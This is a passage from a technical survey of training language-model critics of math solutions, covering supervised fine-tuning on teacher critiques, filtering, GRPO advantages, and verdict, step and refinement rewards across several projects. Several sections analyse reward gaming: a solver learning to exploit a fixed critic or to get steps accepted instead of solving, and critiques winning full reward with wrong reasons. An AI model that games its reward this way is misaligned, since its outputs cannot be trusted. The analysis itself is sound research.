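| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1 | |
| After SFT on 4,500 critiques | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on 14,200 automatically labeled solutions | 63.5 | 9.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on 40,700 human-labeled solutions | 67.1 | 13.0 |

Most of the improvement, 20 of the 29 to 33 points, came from supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning raised the student's average score almost to that of its teacher, which is ten times larger and averages 54.6 when prompted for an ordinary critique. Reinforcement learning then raised the student's score well above the teacher's.

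Both versions of DeepCritic base the reward on the index of the first error as well as the verdict, so a critic that correctly rejects a solution but identifies the wrong step scores 0. The results therefore don't show what happens when the reward depends only on the verdict. Even the version with automatic labels started from critiques that the researchers had filtered using human labels.

The finished critic can also help a much larger solver. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct revised the MATH-500 solutions that the 7B critic had rejected, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%.

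### Other sources of critiques

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trains Llama-3-70B-Instruct on critiques written by GPT-4-Turbo. If a solution's final answer is wrong, the researchers keep a critique only if it reports an error and a revision starting from that step reaches the right answer. If the final answer is right, they keep a critique only if it reports no error. GPT-4-Turbo tries again whenever a critique is rejected. The trained Llama model then critiques its own solutions to produce a second batch of critiques, with GPT-4-Turbo writing them where the Llama model repeatedly fails.

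To find out whether the written reasoning matters, Zheng, Lou and colleagues trained two more critics without it. One wrote only a label for each step, and the other only a verdict on the whole solution. On MATH-500 the results were:

| Critic writes | Wrong solutions it rejects | Rejections that are justified | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning and step labels | 73.7% | 66.1% | 72.2% |
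| step labels only | 35.9% | 80.2% | 63.8% |
| verdict only | 39.0% | 84.4% | 63.0% |

With written reasoning, the critic catches about twice as many wrong solutions but also raises more false alarms. Step labels without reasoning hardly improve on a bare verdict. The comparison is imperfect because each critic appears to have judged its own solutions, and the one that reasons is also the best solver. Critic-CoT training also raised the student's own accuracy as a solver on MATH-500 from 50.4% to 57.6%, whereas training on GPT-4-Turbo's solutions lowered it to 48.0%.

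Khalifa and colleagues needed far fewer examples for their critic, ThinkPRM. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long critiques of PRM800K solutions, and the researchers kept 1,000 that were in the right format, not too long, and in agreement with the human label on every step. These contain about 8,000 step labels. The student models could already reason at length but often failed as critics. Some solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. After SFT, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points on the two Olympiad-level subsets of ProcessBench. Much of this gain probably comes from learning to finish a critique and give readable labels, since it seems too large to come entirely from new mathematical skill learned from 1,000 examples.

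In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher model, QwQ-32B, analyzes a step in words and writes a Python program to check it. The researchers run the program and return the output to the teacher, which then labels the step. They compare its labels with Monte Carlo labels and discard the whole solution if the two disagree on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidate solutions and left 23,000 examples.

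Their Monte Carlo rule also differs from those in the previous section. It divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and counts the step as wrong if the ratio is below 0.8. In the cosine problem, one of the invented completers succeeded in eight of eight attempts after step 1 and in three of eight after step 2. The ratio is 0.375, so the new rule correctly puts the error at step 2, whereas the looser rule put it at step 3. The new rule can't correct for a completer that fails after a valid step because the problem is too hard for it. On ProcessBench, the new rule raised the 7B critic's F1 from 73.2 to 75.2.

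Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of the 7B critic on parts of the data. With eight attempts per step, the F1 scores were:

| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Step labels only | 60.0 |
| Labels and code checks | 69.6 |
| Labels and written reasoning | 78.8 |
| All three | 80.5 |

As in Critic-CoT, written reasoning helps a great deal. Code adds less than two points to it.

The remaining project, Mirror-Critique, does not use a strong teacher. Yang, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a reference solution and a solution to judge. They told it to explain step by step why the judged solution was right or wrong, without mentioning the reference. Comparing two solutions is easier than judging one alone, so a small model can produce useful critiques. They kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict, which left 116,000 to 170,000 examples, depending on the student model.

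The drawback is that the teacher has information the student will lack. In one example, the problem is to find the smallest number of games among 16 teams such that any three teams include two that have played each other. The solution's answer is 65. The critique correctly gives the calculation as 120 − 64 = 56 but doesn't show where the 64 comes from. A student trained on such critiques may learn to state corrections without deriving them.

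### Why critiques with bad reasons pass the filter

All the filters in the last three sections are forms of rejection sampling, in which the teacher writes critiques, often several for the same solution, and the researchers keep only those that pass a test. The simplest test is whether the critique's verdict matches the outcome label. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a version of this test, dropping the critiques GPT-5 writes for a solution if GPT-5's label for the final answer disagrees with the answer check.

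A verdict has only two possible values, so a critique can easily get it right by luck. Suppose a teacher writes 100 critiques of a wrong solution to a hard problem. Ten find the actual error, 30 flag a correct step, and 60 approve the solution. A filter that checks only the verdict removes the 60 approvals and keeps the other 40, of which 30 give a bad reason. On an easier problem, 80 might find the error, ten flag a correct step, and ten approve the solution, so only ten of the 90 that remain are bad. Faulty critiques are therefore concentrated on the hard problems, where the student most needs good examples. Letting the teacher retry until it passes makes this worse, since even a teacher that guesses at random gets the verdict right within five attempts 97% of the time.

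Several groups have read samples of their training critiques to see how many were sound:

| Project | Filter | Sound critiques in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Critique Fine-Tuning | none reported | about 80% of 50 |
| Mirror-Critique | right verdict | 80% and 77% in two samples of 30 |
| Critic-CoT, wrong solutions | reports an error, and a revision succeeds | 86% on GSM8K, 85% on MATH |
| Critic-CoT, right answers | reports no error | 100% on GSM8K, 92% on MATH |

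The samples are small and the standards differ, so the table can't be used to rank the filters. It does show that a successful revision doesn't guarantee a sound critique. In about one case in seven, the critique named the wrong step or gave the wrong reason, but the revision still reached the right answer. The 8% of unsound approvals on MATH are flawed positives that the critic passed. The same rule also discards critiques that correctly report a flaw in a solution with the right answer.

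Both Khalifa and colleagues and Yang, Chen and colleagues keep only critiques whose step labels all match human labels. This removes critiques that blame the wrong step, but not those that name the right step for the wrong reason. Khalifa and colleagues note that some spurious critiques may remain.

People who check critiques by hand can make the same kind of mistake. Wang, Yue and Chen print a critique in which GPT-4o approved a solution with the wrong roots for the polynomial 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. They correctly judge the solution wrong, so their own critique would pass a filter that checks only the verdict. But they place the error in the solution's last simplification. The solution had already miscalculated the quantity under the square root, so the roots they offer instead are also wrong. Multiplying the polynomial by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28, whose roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86.

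### Why researchers still begin with SFT

Imitating critiques does not always produce a useful critic. When Yang, Guo and colleagues used their SFT critics to weight the votes of 16 solutions, accuracy was 55.5% with the smaller solver and 62.2% with the larger one, about the same as plain voting. Results for revision are mixed. In *Critique-RL* (2025), SFT critics raised accuracy on MATH by 7.3 points with a 3B model and 6.1 points with a 7B model, and critics trained by reinforcement learning usually did better. In RefCritic, however, Tang and colleagues found that critiques from SFT critics barely helped solvers revise their work.

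SFT nevertheless solves a practical problem for reinforcement learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-Math models almost never produced a usable critique and often repeated the instructions or copied the solution instead. If no critique in a group contains a readable verdict, all of them score 0, and GRPO has no better critique to reinforce.

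## Rewarding a critic when its verdict matches the answer

Once a critic ends its critiques with a readable verdict, a program can compare each verdict with the outcome label. The verdict-agreement reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, regardless of the step judgments. A critique that approves the cosine solution therefore gets a reward of 0, even if most of its comments are sound.

Some researchers add a format reward for following the required layout. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives each critique a format score that starts at 1 and falls with each broken rule, such as a missing justification or step numbers that don't match the solution. This score is multiplied by 0.8 and added to the verdict-agreement reward. A perfectly formatted critique therefore earns 1.8 if its verdict is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. A critique with the right verdict but a format score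 of 0 earns 1. The heavy weight on format suits this critic, which had no supervised fine-tuning and had to learn the layout during reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues, whose starting models could already follow formatting instructions, reward only the verdict.

### From rewards to advantages

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, which needs fewer computing resources than methods that train a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Reinforcement learning researchers also call that second model a "critic", which is why Fan and colleagues describe GRPO as "critic-free" although they use it to train a critic.

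The advantage of a critique measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the critique's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a critique more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the critic writes five critiques of the cosine solution, three concluding "wrong" and two concluding "right". The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6. The squared differences from the mean are 0.16 three times and 0.36 twice. They average 0.24, so the standard deviation is s = √0.24 ≈ 0.49. The three critiques that conclude "wrong" get an advantage of 0.4/0.49 ≈ +0.82, and the other two get −0.6/0.49 ≈ −1.22.

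This calculation follows the definition of s in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size, as much statistical software does, gives +0.73 and −1.10. According to *OR Else* (2026), this convention, the group size and the variety of rewards in the group all affect how informative and how variable the estimate is. Fan and colleagues don't divide by s, so their method would give +0.4 and −0.6.

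### One advantage for every word of a critique

Every token of a critique, meaning every word or piece of a word, gets the same advantage, step comments and labels included. The effect on step labels depends on how they are distributed over the group, for example like this:

| Critique | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Verdict | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong | wrong | +0.82 |
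| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | +0.82 |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | +0.82 |
| D | right | right | right | right | −1.22 |
| E | right | right | right | right | −1.22 |

Adding up the advantages of the critiques that give each label shows roughly which labels this update favors. All five critiques approve step 0, and their advantages cancel out, so that label barely changes. Step 2 contains the mistake, and the update correctly favors "wrong" (+2.45) over "right" (−2.45). But the update worsens the judgment of step 1, which is correct. The label "right", given by A, B, D and E, totals −0.82, while "wrong", given only by C, totals +0.82.

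These sums leave out the length of the critiques and the reasoning before each label. A and B also score the same, although B might have rejected step 2 for a bad reason.

### Lopsided and unanimous groups

The advantages depend on how many of the five critiques reach the right verdict:

| Right verdicts | Right verdict gets | Wrong verdict gets | The same without dividing by s |
|---|---|---|---|
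| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 | +0.8, −0.2 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 | +0.6, −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 | +0.4, −0.6 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 | +0.2, −0.8 |
| 0 or 5 | | | no update |

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This can harm a critic when a faulty checker has marked a correct solution "wrong". A good critic might approve the solution in four critiques and raise a false complaint in the fifth. The false complaint then gets the largest positive advantage in the table.

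The division can also magnify small differences in format. Suppose five of Zha and colleagues' critiques all reach the right verdict, but four receive the full reward of 1.8 and the fifth receives 1.6 because of a formatting slip. The advantages are +0.5 for each of the four and −2.0 for the fifth, the same as if the fifth had reached the wrong verdict.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the critic learns nothing from the group. This happens often with verdicts, because only two are possible. A critic that judges a given solution correctly 90% of the time gives four identical verdicts in 66% of groups of four. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran into this problem with groups of four. Its 7B critic soon wrote nearly identical judgments, and training stalled after about 200 updates.

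### The clipped objective

Training often updates the model several times on one batch of critiques. Xiong and colleagues, for example, split each batch of 1,024 prompts into four parts and update the model after each part. The advantages describe critiques that an older version of the model wrote, so GRPO limits how much moving away from that version can improve the training objective.

For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the critique. The training program maximizes the average over all tokens of

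min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has risen by 20%. For a token with a negative advantage, there is nothing more to gain once its probability has fallen by 20%.

A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2% before the incentive stops, so unusual judgments become more common only slowly. Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on this relative increase to 28% to keep the critic's judgments varied, which led to higher rewards during training. Many versions of GRPO also apply a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Zha and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 0.001, and Fan and colleagues leave it out.

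The averaging method also matters. Both teams average first over the tokens of each critique and then over critiques. If two critiques with wrong verdicts have 500 and 2,000 tokens, each token of the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. This lower penalty per token can favor longer responses. *Stepwise Think-Critique* instead averages over all tokens in the group, which gives longer texts more influence.

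### RL Tango: training a solver and a critic in turn

In Tango, Zha and colleagues used this algorithm to train a critic and a solver side by side. A solver trained with a fixed critic may learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, and a critic trained on one set of solutions may do badly once the solver has changed. Tango's critic keeps learning from the solver's latest solutions.

The solver was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which first learned to mark its steps through SFT on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The critic started directly from Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model that is worse at mathematics than the solver but can process longer texts. The critic had to comment on each step, label that step "correct" or "incorrect", and then give a verdict on the whole solution.

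The critic first trained alone for 40 updates to learn the layout and reach a reasonable accuracy. After that, the solver received three updates for every critic update. In the main experiments the solver had 200 updates, so the critic had roughly 107, including the first 40. Early on, most of the solver's answers were wrong, and the critic tended to answer "wrong" every time. Zha and colleagues countered this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution.

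The solver received an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each step, it also received +1/K if the critic labeled the step correct and −1/K if the critic labeled it incorrect, where K is the number of steps. Dividing by K keeps the solver from collecting more reward just by writing more steps.

Zha and colleagues normalize these step rewards over all the steps in the group, as GRPO does with outcome rewards. Each token's step advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones. Suppose the critic approves steps 0 and 1 of the cosine solution and rejects steps 2, 3 and 4. If every solution in the group has five steps and the two labels are equally common, the normalized rewards are +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1. The sums are:

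| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step advantage | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Step 2, where the mistake is, gets the heaviest penalty. The outcome reward alone would penalize every step equally. Steps 0 and 1 are correct but still get a negative advantage, because they led to a bad continuation.

The solver's final advantage is a weighted average of the two kinds, with the weight on the step advantage starting at 0.1 under GRPO and decaying to 0.001. The decay gives the critic more influence early in training, when the solver is still trying out approaches, and reduces the risk that the solver later learns to get its steps accepted rather than to solve the problem. Even a weight of 0.1 can have a large effect, because the step advantages are sums. If the critic rejected every step of a 17-step solution, under the same assumptions as before, the first step would have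 a step advantage of −17, which would contribute −1.7 to the final advantage.

### Critiques of one solution or of several

Fan and colleagues sample several critiques of the same solution, so differences in reward within a group come only from the critiques. Tango's formula for the critic's advantage instead compares critiques of different solutions to one problem. But the algorithm in Tango's appendix samples one solution per problem and then several critiques of it, which conflicts with the formula.

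The choice of group affects what the critic can learn. Suppose the solver writes four wrong solutions and one right one, and the critic rejects them all. If the group mixes critiques of different solutions, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the false rejection gets an advantage of −2.0. Five rejections of the same solution would all earn the same reward, so the critic would learn nothing from them. Mixed groups can therefore correct a critic that always gives the same verdict.

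But a group that mixes critiques of different solutions gives less credit for a difficult judgment than a group about a single solution. Suppose a mixed group has one critique for each of five solutions. Four are easy to judge, and the fifth contains a subtle error that the critic finds once in five attempts. When the critic finds it, all five critiques earn 1, so the critique that found the error gets an advantage of 0. If all five critiques had been about the subtle case and only one had succeeded, that critique would have had an advantage of +2.0.

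### What Tango achieved

On ProcessBench, Tango's critic averaged 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It had never seen a step label:

| Subset | Tango's critic | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Skywork-PRM-7B | EurusPRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1 | 36.5 | 70.8 | 56.6 |
| MATH | 48.2 | 36.6 | 53.6 | 43.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.8 | 29.7 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 36.3 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
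| Average | 43.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 | 35.1 |

The 11.3-point difference doesn't measure what training added, because Tango's critic started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the Instruct version was fine-tuned separately from that base. Zha and colleagues don't report a ProcessBench score for the base model or for the critic after its warm-up.

Skywork's PRM does much better than Tango's critic on grade-school problems but much worse on the Olympiad subsets. EurusPRM also learned from outcome labels, but it is a discriminative model that writes no reasoning.

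The solver also improved. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and on four tests of other kinds of reasoning:

| Training of the solver | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.8 | 52.8 |
| GRPO on final answers | 37.0 | 57.6 |
| GRPO with Tango's critic | 46.1 | 61.1 |

Replacing GRPO with either of two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave gains of 9.5 and 9.8 points in mathematics, so the result doesn't depend on the details of GRPO. The average over five tests is better evidence than the AIME 2025 result that Zha and colleagues highlight, because the doubling of accuracy there, from 10% to 20%, is a rise from three problems to six.

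After 300 updates, Tango's solver averaged 49.5 in mathematics. A solver trained with PRIME, an earlier method that updates a discriminative PRM alongside the solver, averaged 44.8 with the same starting model and data. Zha and colleagues suggest that written, randomly sampled judgments are harder for a solver to exploit than fixed scores. This is plausible, but PRIME differs from Tango in several ways, and none of their experiments isolates the effect of the type of judgment.

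The solver reportedly needed only 60 updates to match what ordinary GRPO achieved in 200. That count seems to leave out the critic's own training, which would add 40 warm-up updates and about 20 more during the solver's training. The critic also has to write a critique of every solution the solver produces.

### A right verdict with wrong reasons

One critique in Zha and colleagues' paper shows how much the reward leaves unchecked. The problem is to find how many integers n make the square root of (log n² − (log n)²)/(log n − 3) a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The solver's 17-step solution gives 1,000, but the right answer is 901, because n can be 1 or any integer from 100 to 999.

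The critic approves the first ten steps and rejects the rest. It rejects step 11 on the grounds that n can't lie between 0 and 1, but the interval in that step is for log n, and the step is harmless. The first real mistake is in step 12, which treats a positive number divided by a negative one as positive. The critic rejects this step too, but gives the same reason as for step 11. It later corrects two of the solver's signs, then concludes that counting n = 1 was a mistake and gets 899.

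The critique earns the full verdict-agreement reward because its verdict, "incorrect", is right. But it would count as a failure on ProcessBench because it places the first error one step too early.

### Stepwise Think-Critique: one model in both roles

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, a single 1.5B model solves the problem and critiques its own steps. After each step, it writes a short justification and a label of 1 or 0. The last step contains the final answer, and the critique reward is 1 if the last label agrees with the answer check. As in Tango, earlier labels don't affect this reward.

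When one model both solves a problem and critiques its own solution, it can reach a wrong answer and correctly label it 0. Applying the critique reward to the whole text would then reinforce the bad solution along with the good verdict. The researchers therefore apply the critique advantage only to critique tokens. They apply the reward for a right answer, and a small format reward, to all tokens because the critiques can influence the next step of the solution.

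After SFT on GPT-5's critiques, the model trained for about 450 updates without the critique reward. For about 450 more, the program switched between rewarding answers and rewarding critiques every 40 updates, to keep the two goals from interfering with each other. For comparison, the researchers trained a version that never received the critique reward:

| Judgments of | Measure | Without critique reward | With critique reward |
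|---|---|---|---|
| final answers | right ones accepted | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| | wrong ones rejected | 21.2% | 42.6% |
| | F1 | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| single steps | right ones accepted | 93.9% | 85.1% |
| | wrong ones rejected | 31.6% | 57.3% |
| | F1 | 46.4 | 67.4 |

This is a cleaner comparison than Tango's, because both versions share a starting model and a first stage of training. Judgments of single steps improved about as much as judgments of answers, although the reward depended only on the last label. Part of the improvement may come from reporting errors more often, since the share of steps that the model labeled as wrong rose from 11% to 23%. GPT-5-mini estimated the true share at 19%.

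These F1 scores aren't comparable with ProcessBench scores because they count every step instead of only the first error, and the step labels come from GPT-5-mini. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabeled the steps of the AIME problems, it agreed with GPT-5-mini on 88% of them but marked only 10% as wrong, compared with GPT-5-mini's 19%. The model's F1 on those problems hardly changed with the new labels. The researchers also tried ProcessBench, but the model was too small to give error numbers reliably in the required format.

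A model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake. For example, one model converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million, then approved the step in its critique.

Solving accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.4%, and was about the same (48.5%) when the trained model left out the critiques. The researchers also tried adding the step labels to the solution's reward, much as Tango does. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points, and they concluded that the change brought no robust gain. Tango's larger gains came from a separate 7B critic and a step weight that decayed during training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

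### StepWiser: a reward for every step judgment

Xiong and colleagues object that verdict-only training assumes a model must learn to judge steps well to judge answers well. Their critic, StepWiser, is instead rewarded for each step it judges. It reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict of "positive" or "negative". It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a Monte Carlo label for that step.

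The labels came from sampling 16 continuations from each step. Teaching the solver to divide its work into larger, self-contained steps reduced the average from 9.9 to 6.8 steps per solution. A solution still needed about 109 continuations, and labeling the data for the 7B critic took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs. Training the critic took another five days.

They compared three labeling rules. The first accepts a step if any continuation succeeds, like the looser rule described earlier. The second compares the success rate after the step with the rate before it, as GenPRM does, but with a threshold of 0.7 for the 7B critic. The third adds the success rate after the step to 0.8 times the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and accepts the step if the total is positive.

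Suppose the success rate falls from 50% to 6.25%. The chance of at least one success in four attempts then falls from 94% to 23%, a change of −0.71. The total is 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ −0.51, so this rule rejects the step, while the looser rule accepts it. The 7B critic averaged 53.8 on ProcessBench with the looser rule, 60.5 with the ratio and 61.9 with the combined rule.

Xiong and colleagues compare their 61.9 with Tango's 43.9 and conclude that step labels give a much richer training signal than outcomes. Their experiments show that other parts of the method also matter a lot. With the ratio rule, the score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 when the critic judged without written reasoning, and also to 47.9 when they kept the reasoning but stopped balancing positive and negative examples.

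Tango and StepWiser also differ in their starting models and training problems, and StepWiser analyzes each step separately, while Tango's critic covers the whole solution in one text. The 18-point gap between them is therefore weak evidence about the effect of their rewards. Fan and colleagues later reached 77.7 by rewarding only the verdicts of a newer 4B model, which had scored 63.8 before training.

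The StepWiser critic can also check a solver's steps as the solver works. When the 7B critic rejected a step, the solver discarded it and tried again, up to five times. Average accuracy on two mathematics tests rose from 57.4% to as much as 63.3%, compared with at most 61.5% with a discriminative PRM trained on the same labels.

### What each reward leaves unchecked

| Method | The program checks | Full reward is still possible with |
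|---|---|---|
| Tango | the verdict and the format | wrong step labels and bad reasons |
| Stepwise Think-Critique | the label of the final answer and the format | wrong labels on all earlier steps and bad reasons |
| StepWiser | the judgment of one step | bad reasons, or a wrong judgment that matches a wrong label |
| DeepCritic | the first-error index | bad reasons, or a wrong index that matches a wrong label |

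Rewarding single steps solves the problem with critique C, which rejected the valid step 1 of the cosine solution and still had a positive advantage. StepWiser would judge step 1 separately and receive a reward of 0 for rejecting it, provided the Monte Carlo label was right. The advantage would also apply only to the analysis of that step, so a good comment on step 2 couldn't offset a bad one on step 1.

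However, Monte Carlo labels can leave a correct criticism unrewarded. If the completer sometimes reaches the right answer despite the wrong sign in step 2, the looser rule labels that step correct, and a critic that flags the error gets a reward of 0. Verdict-agreement would reward the same criticism because the solution's final answer is wrong.

The methods also differ in what the critic can read. Tango's critic reads the whole solution, including the final answer, so it can reject a solution because the answer looks implausible or differs from one it worked out itself. StepWiser and the model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* usually have to judge a step before they can see any answer. A critic that can't see the answer can't use it to skip checking the steps, but it also loses a legitimate clue, because an absurd answer often prompts a careful reader to go back and look for the mistake.

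## Rewarding a critique by whether it fixes the solution

A verdict tells the solver whether to try again, but not what to change. In an early experiment for RefCritic, Tang and colleagues tested how much accurate verdicts help. They used SFT to train critics from two 14B models, on about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model that all gave the right verdict. Each critic then judged its base model's solutions to the AIME 2025 problems, and the base model revised the ones that the critic rejected:

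| Solver | Critic | Verdict accuracy | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (14.4% right at first) | untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| | after SFT | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (49.2% right at first) | untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| | after SFT | 78.9% | 51.4% |

For the Qwen model, verdict accuracy rose by 29 points, but the solver barely improved. Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that many reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning. Others located the error but gave vague advice or just repeated what the problem asked for.

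The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks. The solver was wrong about 86% of the time, so a critic that always answered "wrong" would be right just as often on an ordinary sample of its solutions. Verdict accuracy is therefore a poor goal on its own, because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions and doesn't measure whether the comments are useful.

A critic of computer programs can also get better at judging solutions without getting better at helping to fix them. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic of solutions to programming problems. SFT raised its verdict score, an average of F1 on passing and failing programs, from 61.2 to 68.6. But the share of programs that passed all tests after revision stayed at 8.4%, because the revisions broke nearly as many programs as they fixed.

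### RefCritic's two rewards

Tang and colleagues therefore added a refinement reward, which depends on what the solver does with the critique. Let c be the outcome label and ĉ the critic's verdict, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The solver revises the solution m times after reading the critique, and k of the revisions reach the right answer. The rewards are:

R_verdict = 1 if ĉ = c, and 0 otherwise

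R_refine = k/m if c = 0 and ĉ = 0, and 0 otherwise

R = R_verdict + λR_refine

The refinement reward, weighted by λ, is zero when the original solution is right, when the critic approves a wrong solution, or when all the revisions fail.

In the previous section, critiques A, B and C of the cosine solution all gave the right verdict and got the same advantage, +0.82. Suppose that A explains the sign error well and six of eight revisions succeed. B rejects the same step for a bad reason and two succeed, and C also rejects the valid step 1 and one succeeds. With λ = 1, GRPO gives:

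| Critique | Verdict reward | Refinement reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | +1.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.60 |
| C | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | +0.43 |
| D and E (approve the solution) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |

The best critique now gains the most. C also gains, so training still reinforces its false complaint, though less than before. The refinement reward also helps when all the critiques correctly reject a solution, because verdict rewards alone would then be equal and provide no training signal.

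As a side effect, this reward biases the critic toward rejecting solutions. Suppose the critic assigns probability q to a solution being wrong, and half of the revisions would succeed if it is. The expected reward is then 1.5q for rejecting the solution and 1 − q for approving it, so rejecting has the higher expected reward whenever q is above 40%.

The refinement reward also takes a lot of computation. Tang and colleagues sampled eight critiques of each solution and eight revisions for each critique, for up to 64 revisions per solution. To save computing time, they trained for 600 updates with only the verdict reward (λ = 0), then for 300 more with λ = 1.

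### How much each reward adds

This table gives the share of right answers after one round of critique and revision, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the solver:

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward, 600 updates | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, 900 updates | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
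| Verdict reward, 600 updates, then both rewards, 300 updates | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The AIME 2025 score rises from 18.5% to 21.2% when the refinement reward is added, but training the critic for longer on verdicts alone produces 1.1 of those 2.7 points. Compared with the SFT model, the full method gains 6.2 points on this test, and verdict-only training of the same length gains 4.6. On the other two tests, verdict-only training produces 6.5 of the full method's 7.8 points and 7.0 of its 9.1. The verdict reward therefore produces 74% to 83% of the gain from reinforcement learning on these three tests.

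The refinement reward helped the R1-distilled model even less. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 51.3% after SFT, 55.1% with the verdict reward and 56.3% after the last stage. The last stage lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 points on OlympiadBench. This model has no verdict-only run of equal length, so even the 1.2-point gain on AIME 2025 may come from the extra updates.

Rewarding verdicts with reinforcement learning helped revision much more than SFT did, even though SFT had also raised verdict accuracy. One difference is that reinforcement learning lengthened the Qwen critic's output from about 500 tokens to 3,500, which leaves room to check the solution. More reliable verdicts also protect correct solutions and send more of the wrong ones back for another try. Tang and colleagues didn't test a version in which the solver is told only the verdict, so their results can't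 separate the effect of better comments from that of better-chosen retries.

### Refinement rewards without a verdict reward

*Critique-RL* starts from the opposite problem. The researchers first trained a solver to follow critiques and then froze it. In preliminary experiments on GSM8K with 3B models, they rewarded the critic only for the correctness of the solver's answers, and tried three ways of doing so:

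| Original → revised answer | Refinement correctness | Change in correctness | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement and change rewards made the critic too cautious, so the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected hardly any more wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the solver fixed more wrong answers but also abandoned more right ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong solutions and worsened them on the other kind.

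The change reward is the refinement reward minus the correctness of the original answer. The critique can't affect that correctness, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of training, and the two rewards should fail in the same way. Both probably favor caution because most GSM8K solutions are already right, and approving them is the easiest way to earn the reward. The correction reward gives right solutions a fifth of the weight, which shifts training toward finding errors. GRPO with several critiques per solution would remove this difference, because dividing by the standard deviation of the critiques' rewards cancels the factor of 0.2.

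None of these rewards depends on the critique's verdict, so a critique can call a correct solution wrong and still earn full reward if the solver keeps the same answer.

Refinement rewards don't always harm verdicts, however. Xie and colleagues rewarded their programming critic only for whether the revised program passed its tests. The pass rate after revision rose from 8.4% to 11.8%, while the verdict score rose only from 68.6 to 69.1. Their critic had already learned to judge programs during SFT, from critiques written with knowledge of the test results, which may have kept its verdicts from getting worse.

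### Critique-RL's two stages

*Critique-RL* addresses this by training verdicts first. Stage I uses the verdict-agreement reward for 500 updates. Stage II, also 500 updates, rewards a correct revised answer, keeps a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalizes the critic for drifting from its stage I version. Unlike RefCritic's refinement reward, the one in stage II also applies to solutions that were correct from the start, so the critic loses reward if its comments make the revised answer wrong.

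With 7B models as solver and critic, the results were as follows. Each cell gives the solver's accuracy after revision, then the critic's verdict accuracy:

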